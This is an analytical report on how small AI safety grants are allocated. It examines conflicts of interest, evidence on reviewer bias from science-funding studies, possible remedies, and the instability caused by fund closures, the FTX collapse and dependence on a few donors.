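| Person | Programs for which they have judged or approved grants |
|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Long-Term Future Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons |
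| Caleb Parikh | Long-Term Future Fund, ARM Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Lowe Lundin | Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Thomas Larsen | Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund |
| Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech | Manifund, grantmaking.ai |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Manifund, grantmaking.ai, Falcon Fund |

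If an applicant has a 10 percent chance at each of four independent programs, the chance of at least one grant is 34 percent. If the same evaluators decide all four in the same way, the chance stays at 10 percent. The real figure is somewhere in between, since most programs also have their own evaluators. Overlap can help an applicant whom a shared evaluator already likes, but a stranger who fails to persuade the shared evaluators has fewer other programs to try.

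Overlapping roles have caused some public concern. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which one of the fund's managers, Habryka, had founded. Lightcone waived its usual 5 percent fees, or about $100,000. A reader who replied to the fund's announcement approved of the waiver but thought it did not address the larger problem, which was that the field is so small that many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the funders. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if the funders recognized it.

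Critics seldom name particular grants. One said publicly that there had been a few cases at EA Funds, but replied by private message when asked for examples. That may be considerate to the recipients, but it means outsiders can't check the claim.

### The argument over letting friends vote

The Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft policy shows how closely the managers' social and professional lives overlapped. Besides the rules on partners and housemates, it called for managers to consider disclosing major favors they had received from an applicant and intense shared experiences, such as meditation retreats. It also covered old quarrels and competition with a manager's own organization, because knowing a manager can also hurt an applicant.

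The draft's author feared that excluding managers with conflicts of interest would punish applicants for working with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know good projects. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that grew out of projects Open Philanthropy's staff had worked on. Some of those staff later took jobs there. He thought they knew the most about whether to fund the center, and that it might never have existed without them.

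A critic replied that managers could sit out the vote and still share what they knew, so their colleagues would have to look into the grant themselves. The author had never seen a group make this work. In his experience, managers who withdrew from the vote also stopped arguing for the grant.

Another critic objected that Open Philanthropy was a poor model because it advised a few donors who could see its private information, while the Long-Term Future Fund's public donors had to rely on what the fund published. The author agreed about disclosure and planned to publish conflicts of interest for a while, then let donors judge whether they had led to bad grants. Disclosure could expose a bad grant to a friend, but not a good application that was rejected because the applicant had no friend on the fund.

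Other funders treat conflicts of interest as a reason to reject an application. Scott Alexander turned down some good ideas in 2025 because of complicated conflicts, according to Astral Codex Ten, so his connections kept some applicants from getting a grant.

### Strangers who succeeded

The strongest evidence that grants aren't limited to people with connections is that strangers get them. Austin Chen funded Johnny Lin's Neuronpedia after Lin posted it publicly, and gave $5,000 to Safe AI Germany without speaking to its founder. BlueDot makes hundreds of grants through a short form, and *Lightcone Commons* accepts applications from abroad.

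Funders also have a reason to want unfamiliar applicants. EA Funds expects some of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have thought to ask for, and it would miss them if it supported only its managers' friends. But wanting such projects doesn't make them easier to judge. The funder in the model has no preference at all and still rejects almost 99 percent of strangers.

One Manifund regrantor said that living in Latin America hardly affected what they funded. This could mean that location doesn't bias regrantors, or that this regrantor's professional contacts were mostly elsewhere, in which case living there wouldn't help local applicants much.

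Applicants' public accounts mostly fit the idea that funders lack information. For example, one regrantor told Jonas Kgomo that he wasn't well placed to judge an African AI lab, and Sean Peters expected distance to make contact with mentors harder. But regrantors are unlikely to tell an applicant that they would rather fund a friend, and people who get no answer have little to report. Public accounts from rejected applicants also seem rare.

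### What studies of science funding have found

Researchers have measured the effect of connections much more carefully at large science funders. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) studied 93,558 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Li compared applicants in the same NIH committee meeting who had citations from the same number of reviewers, but from different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary members, but the two groups have similar scientific records. She couldn't just compare cited applicants with uncited ones, because better scientists get more citations. To measure quality, she counted citations of the applicants' papers on the proposed topic that came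 out too early for the grant to have affected them. Applicants often publish this work even if the NIH rejects them, so she could also measure the quality of rejected applications.

One more related permanent committee member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 percent. About 0.5 points of this came from bias, the same gain as from a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But committees were also over 50 percent more responsive to quality when a permanent member knew the applicant's area, which helped strong applicants and could hurt weak ones.

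Li estimates that the NIH's grants would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer publications and citations if committees had ignored these relationships. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), says more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her concern that even bias that comes with useful expertise can keep newcomers out. A student at a rural institution, for example, might decide not to enter a field that seems clubby.

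Li's results support using managers who know the research, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, but they don't support letting applicants' friends vote. The NIH already barred applicants' coauthors, advisers and colleagues from the discussion and the vote, so the decisions she studied excluded most close personal ties. Her applicants also had publication records and were asking for an average of $1.7 million. Someone who wants $20,000 for a first project has much less to show, so differences in what evaluators know are probably larger in small-grant programs.

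Sharing a country with applicants seems to give reviewers less useful knowledge. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, studied all 37,073 applications to the European Research Council from 2019 to 2023. Several reviewers score each proposal, so the economists could compare scores for the same proposal and adjust for each reviewer's usual generosity. In the first stage, reviewers who shared both citizenship and country of work with the applicant scored the project 0.164 points higher on a five-point scale, or 16 percent of a standard deviation.

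This advantage remained after Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub accounted for similar research topics and shared coauthors. They also reasoned that reviewers with better information should give more very low scores as well as more very high ones. Reviewers from the same country as the applicant gave more high scores but not more low ones, which looks more like preference than knowledge. Reviewers at elite institutions didn't particularly favor applicants from other elite institutions.

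The effect on who got money was fairly small. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub estimate that applicants in the five countries with the most applications gained 0.9 percentage points in success rate over other applicants because more panel members shared their country or citizenship. That is about 6 percent of the average success rate of 14.2 percent. Unlike the comparison of individual scores, this estimate can't fully rule out differences in proposal quality.

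Favoritism could matter more in a small-grant program, where one person often decides, with no colleagues to offset a generous score. But even favoritism several times as strong would produce a much smaller gap than poor information does in the model. The model's error sizes are invented, so this comparison shows only that a large gap can arise without much favoritism.

Small-grant programs ask applicants for references, who may be biased toward the applicants who name them. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (Severin, Martins and colleagues, 2020) examined 38,250 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation, which used to let applicants suggest reviewers. Suggested reviewers gave scores about half a point higher than other reviewers on a six-point scale, and the foundation dropped the practice. They may have scored higher partly because they understood the work better,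 which the study couldn't test because it didn't follow the projects' results. An applicant who knows prominent researchers can also name more persuasive references.

### Would hidden names, local regrantors or lotteries help?

The most obvious remedy is to hide applicants' names. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues tested this for the NIH in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (2021). New reviewers judged two versions of 1,200 old applications, the original and one with the applicant's identity removed. In the original versions, applications from white scientists scored 0.20 standard deviations better than matched ones from Black scientists. Hiding identities cut the gap to 0.10, but the main planned test of this effect wasn't statistically significant, and reviewers still identified the applicant or research group 22 percent of the time.

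The gap narrowed because white applicants' scores got worse, while Black applicants' scores stayed the same. Something similar happens in the model if the funder loses its extra information about people it knows. The funder then accepts 1.3 percent of each group and rejects most of the good projects. Small grants depend heavily on the person, so an engineer in Lima would want evaluators to see any public work under their own name.

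Removing the identifying details also took two to eight hours per application, plus two to four hours of checking. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had only about three hours for a whole application. A faster method would be to score a short anonymous summary of the plan, then reveal the applicant and score their record separately. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub suggest a similar separation.

Evaluators could also write their reviews before they talk to each other. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators judged 97 projects and could change their scores after seeing other people's. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. This could hurt an applicant the evaluators don't know whose project has one enthusiastic supporter, because the supporter may back down before anyone hears the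 case for it. Recording first opinions privately takes almost no effort, but it makes no difference where one person decides alone.

Local regrantors deal with the information problem more directly. If a regrantor in Nairobi can judge 100 local applicants as well as a Berkeley funder judges its acquaintances, about 13 of them would meet the funding threshold instead of one. But the regrantor needs to know local researchers well, and could favor a different group of friends.

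It's hard to predict how strict local judges would be. European Research Council reviewers were more lenient with applicants from their own country, but in the Swiss study, reviewers in Switzerland gave scores about half a point lower than reviewers abroad. This may be because researchers in a small country see each other as competitors. A program could pair a local regrantor, who checks the people, with a distant specialist, who checks the research, so that each would have to guess less about what the other knows.

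In a partial lottery, evaluators fund the clearly best applications, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among those near the cutoff. *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* argues that lotteries are much more impartial than peer review. None of the small-grant programs seems to use a lottery.

In the model, a lottery would help strangers considerably. About 12 percent of strangers have an estimate between 0.5 and 1, just below the bar, compared with 16 percent of known applicants. If the funder gave grants to a random fifth of these near misses, it would support 3.7 percent of strangers and 16 percent of known applicants in total, and the gap would fall from tenfold to a little over fourfold.

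The extra grants would be worse on average, since near misses are below the bar. But a stranger in this range has a 7 percent chance of a true quality above 2, compared with 0.3 percent for a known applicant. A funder looking for rare successes would therefore do better to hold the lottery only among strangers, or to spend the same money on trial grants, from which it would also learn about the applicants.

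### Comparing the weakest grants

One way to look for favoritism is to compare the later results of insiders and outsiders who only just qualified for a grant. The two groups should do about equally well if the funder holds them to the same standard, but the outsiders should do better if it demands more from them.

The test has to use applicants close to the bar, because averages across all grantees can mislead. In the model, the known applicants who get grants have an average quality of 1.45 and the strangers 1.16, although both groups face a bar of 1. This is because more of the known applicants have estimates far above the bar, while the few successful strangers are mostly just over it. Someone who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that the funder was easier on strangers. Even if the funder required an estimate of 1.2 from strangers, those it funded would average only about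 1.3, which is still below 1.45, so the comparison would not reveal the bias.

Outsiders can't tell which applicants only just got funded without the evaluators' scores, which the programs rarely publish, and Manifund's regrantors don't give scores at all. There would also be few people to compare. A program that funds six strangers might have three or four near the cutoff, and one unusual success would change the result. A funder looking for rare successes might also deliberately fund strangers with lower estimated results, so weaker average results among strangers wouldn't show that it favored them for who they are.

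Later success is a biased measure too. If researchers count jobs at well-known organizations or further grants, insiders will look better partly because their contacts help them again. A $25,000 grant also pays for much more time in Buenos Aires than in San Francisco, so an outsider may produce more with the same money without having been the better applicant. Independent judges could instead rate the work without knowing who did it, if it exists in a form they can read. Li could do something similar even for rejected scientists because many published their work anyway, but the people who want to run a course in Nairobi may leave nothing to rate if they never get the $20,000.

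## How dependable are these programs?

Two large sources of small grants have closed since 2022. The FTX Future Fund collapsed within days and left tens of millions of dollars in promised grants unpaid. The Long-Term Future Fund shrank sharply in 2025, and its managers closed it in August 2026 with money still unspent.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Through 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth about $5 million to $6 million in total each year. For 2025, its public database lists 20 grants worth $1.16 million. Manifund found that the database is missing about 123 of the fund's grants, but a separate EA Funds chart shows the same total for 2025, so the fund's giving probably did fall. For 2026, the database shows $0.69 million and the chart shows $1.52 million.

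The Long-Term Future Fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, more than three times what it gave in 2025, so it didn't close for lack of money. In the announcement, Caleb Parikh wrote that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do, such as Oliver Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons, and that several other funders now made many similar grants. Parikh's doubts about full-time grantmaking also contributed.

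His other reason was legal friction. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and many of the grants Parikh was most excited about were awkward for a charity because they went to individuals, companies, or work close to policy and advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself considering only grants the Centre could comfortably handle. This probably affected small projects more than established charities, since people starting out often apply as individuals. Parikh was speaking for himself, and he wrote that EA Funds was trying to reduce the friction for its new fund.

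The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects that aim to improve the long-term future, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund.

The closure also disrupted a way for smaller donors to give. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the fund passed donations to the Long-Term Future Fund and to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is also closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for an evaluation in 2026. Much of the money donated from October onwards will therefore be held until after another set of evaluations in early 2027.

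### Applicants who waited

The Long-Term Future Fund had become unreliable well before it shrank. The median applicant in 2022 and early 2023 heard back after 29 days, but Bergal also reported a mean of 54 days across the fund's history. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that some applicants waited a very long time. If 90 of 100 applicants heard back after 29 days, the other ten would have to wait an average of 279 days to bring the mean to 54.

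JJ Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field. By July 2022 it had received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. It closed in July 2023. In a reply to *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn wrote that the organization had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund's decision. He was also burnt out, and wouldn't have continued beyond one more grant even if the fund had approved it.

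Hepburn lost sleep over a decision by "someone on the other side of the planet" and worried about how often he could politely ask for news. After he announced the closure, several people told him about similar experiences. Some had received grants more than once but left their work, or the field, because they didn't want to apply again. He acknowledged that his sample was probably worse than average, since he was now hearing from more unhappy applicants than before.

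Other parts of EA Funds had the same problem. A psychotherapist who applied to its Infrastructure Fund stopped taking new clients to leave time for the project. The fund missed the deadline it had said it expected to meet, and Parikh apologized eleven days later.

Bergal also apologized, and accepted a fair share of the blame because she had introduced rolling applications. She thought the fund's part-time managers couldn't keep track of so many separate deadlines. The FTX collapse then brought more applications and made each decision harder. It also left at least one manager extremely busy with the aftermath. Bergal changed the application form to warn that the fund might miss applicants' deadlines and to encourage people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere as well.

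Hepburn thinks certainty matters more than speed. He would rather get an answer after 85 days from a funder that promised 90 than after 35 days from one that promised 30. An average response time doesn't help much, because an applicant who has waited slightly longer than the average can't tell whether the answer will come tomorrow or in two months. He prefers fixed rounds with a decision date that the funder can easily meet.

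Habryka replied that some of the most valuable grants need a very quick answer, while others take a long time to evaluate. A fixed round would delay the easy decisions and force the fund to reject promising applications that it couldn't assess in time. Hepburn answered that different funders should handle the different kinds. The current system is closer to that, since BlueDot decides small requests in days and Lightcone Commons runs rounds.

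But a recommended grant isn't certain until the money arrives. The chief executive of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted that the fund's 2026 round caused "confusion and uncertainty," and the company didn't process some grants that evaluators had recommended. After announcing the results, the fund reduced the recommended total from $64.58 million to $63.13 million. It also withdrew a recommendation to one person because it objected to their public statements.

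A program can also be too expensive to repeat. In the same discussion, Habryka told Hepburn that Lightspeed Grants never held a second round because he had trouble finding money to run it and FTX was suing his organization. The first round had taken $100,000 in payments to evaluators and about eight months of staff time, and he thought he would need roughly $500,000 a year to continue.

### The FTX Future Fund

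The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on a much larger scale than Manifund has. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of the fund's money. When the fund opened in February 2022, it planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year.

The FTX Future Fund's regranting program started with 21 people. Most had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to give away within about six months, according to *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022). The fund wanted people who had ideas its staff would miss and who didn't already have easy access to money. Staff checked each proposed grant for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity rules, usually within 72 hours. They were less willing to approve grants to organizations that the usual funders already supported. The fund paid regrantors based on how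 much they gave and how good their grants were.

The regrantors' names weren't public, so strangers couldn't write to them. Readers who discussed this thought secrecy protected regrantors from flattery and a flood of requests, but one worried it would encourage nepotism and more networking in the Bay Area. People without contacts could apply through an open call, which lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications.

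By April the program had more than 100 regrantors, and the fund had reserved over $100 million for it. In mid-June the fund's grants and investments were as follows:

| How the fund found the project | Grants and investments | Total | Number under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 110 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 6 |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | 3 |

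Regrantors made almost all of the small grants. Their 110 grants under $50,000 came to about $2 million, or about $18,000 each on average. But eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up about $23 million of the $31 million they gave. Manifund's regrantors took three years to give $5.1 million.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's team resigned and warned grantees that it probably couldn't honor its commitments. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* cites an anonymous source who said grantees would never receive about $90 million the fund had promised.

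One of them was Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a PhD at Cambridge in October with a promised grant of $158,000. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that he had expected the money in time for his first bill. His college gave him until January 31 to find another source. Although Cambridge is part of the London hub and he lived near other funders, he couldn't replace the grant and left the day after the deadline.

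People who had already received money from FTX risked having to return it, because US bankruptcy law can require repayment of money received in the 90 days before a bankruptcy. The nonprofit 1Day Sooner had received $350,000 in August 2022 for work on pandemics and vaccines, and didn't dare spend it. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients to return its money by the end of the month.

In *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly writes that FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them. The lawyers decided that the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had still received letters demanding repayment.

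Effective Ventures, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund at the time, was among those that settled. Its *EV updates* says the organization paid $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. BERI, a Berkeley nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money.

FTX's deadline for new claims under US law passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, most grantees whom FTX hadn't sued by then should be safe. But a recipient in New Zealand replied that he wouldn't be completely certain he was safe until a six-year limit under local law had also passed, although he doubted anyone would pursue such a small grant.

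Other funders could replace only part of the money. Open Philanthropy temporarily stopped most of its own funding for long-term risks but still considered urgent requests, according to its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. It also invited affected grantees to apply, without promising to fund them. It eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, enough for about 30 grants of $25,000, and supported some organizations separately. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards for funding at the same time, so people who had lost one funder found it harder to get money from others.

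### Many programs, few donors

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz now fund several of the main programs. The table shows what they have given or pledged. Moskovitz's column includes money from Coefficient Giving. A dash means no contribution seems to be public.

| Program | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | $34.10 million | $29.03 million | None |
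| Lightcone Commons, pledges at launch | $10 million | About $5 million | About $9 million |
| BlueDot Impact, $71 million raised in total | — | At least $25.6 million | Mostly not public |
| Coefficient Giving | — | Most of its money | A growing number |
| Transformative AI Fund | — | — | $0.9 million from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| grantmaking.ai's 2026 round | — | — | $1 million from Anton Makiievskyi |
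| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | — | €50 million from Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | — | — | Many, some anonymous |

A group in Nairobi could seek a speculation grant, a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full round, and money from Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Coefficient. But much of the money behind these five options comes from two fortunes.

The programs' reliance on two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, matters little for an ordinary rejection, because the programs mostly use different evaluators and the donors rarely choose small grants themselves. It matters much more if either donor loses money or changes his mind. Suppose each donor has an independent 10 percent chance of stopping in a given year. If five programs each had their own donor, the chance of losing all five that year would be 1 in 100,000. If the same two donors funded all five, it would be 1 in 100.

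The donors' decisions can also affect each other. Tallinn made his $10 million for Lightcone Commons conditional on another $10 million from other people, so if a large donor had withdrawn early, the round could have lost Tallinn's money too.

Astralis spreads this risk better because it has well over a dozen donors in several countries, and none of them dominates. But it doesn't normally accept applications from strangers, so few small projects benefit.

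### Does distance make a late decision worse?

A late funding decision probably affects many applicants differently depending on where they live, but the evidence is thin. Hepburn wrote that people in Berkeley sometimes described very different experiences of funding from people elsewhere, but did not say how they differed. Nobody seems to have compared what happens to applicants in different places after a late decision.

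EA Funds expects some late applicants to take safe jobs, but the jobs available may differ by location. A researcher in Berkeley might find a few months' work at another AI safety organization, while the engineer in Lima would probably have to return to ordinary software work and might stay there. This difference seems likely, but EA Funds doesn't distinguish between places, and no survey of applicants seems to test it.

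Lower living costs, however, mean that people can get through a delay with smaller savings. At the stipends implied by the Long-Term Future Fund's rules, a two-month delay would leave someone in Buenos Aires $2,000 short and someone in the Bay Area about $23,000 short.

A late decision could also leave too little time to get a visa, for example if a Kenyan researcher receives a grant for a conference in Berkeley only three weeks beforehand. There seem to be no published cases of this. Losing a grant or job is riskier for some people in the hubs, since a foreign researcher in San Francisco may then have to leave the country.

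Payment problems are better documented, since Habryka and BlueDot have both named countries where they can't easily send money. For other countries, funders don't seem to publish how long money takes to arrive after approval.

Delays are more serious when grants are short. Someone with a six-month grant who expects to wait five months for the next decision has to apply again after one month, before they have much to show. Hepburn knew someone who was funded for a year, then rejected when they applied for another. He compared this to losing a job because of a manager the employee has never met. He thinks funders should treat renewals differently from first applications.

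Several years of results don't guarantee a program another grant. AI Safety Camp, which helps new researchers outside the Bay Area and London, had been running for five years when it told donors in its *Funding case* that it was out of money and needed help to hold its tenth camp.

### More places to apply

Applicants have more alternatives than they did when Hepburn closed his organization. In 2023 the main open programs for small AI safety grants were the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund and Lightspeed's single round. On November 1, 2026, Manifund listed six funders that accept general applications, not counting Coefficient's open calls. BlueDot alone gave out $1.18 million between October 15 and November 1, slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund recorded in all of 2025.

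Sharing applications also makes closures less damaging. When the Long-Term Future Fund stopped, many of its applicants moved into Lightcone Commons automatically, while Kettnaker had to start again with a few weeks to find someone. But an application can move only if the applicant has given permission, and applicants still have to persuade the new evaluators.

Most of the alternatives started giving at scale only in 2026 and haven't been through a bad year. Manifund reports that several funders have pulled back. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, which doesn't seem to have materialized. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund appears to be winding down.

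Funders expect much more money soon. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. At that scale, the main shortage would be of organizations that can use the money well, so EA Funds wants to help people start them now. If 0.1 percent of the lower figure went to small AI safety grants, it would pay for 740 grants of $50,000 every year.

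That estimate covers giving to all causes, and people may give less than they intend or give later. Much of the money would depend on the value of AI companies, so a fall in their share prices could affect many new donors at once. Donations that may arrive in 2028 would also come too late to pay salaries at a group that runs out of money in January.
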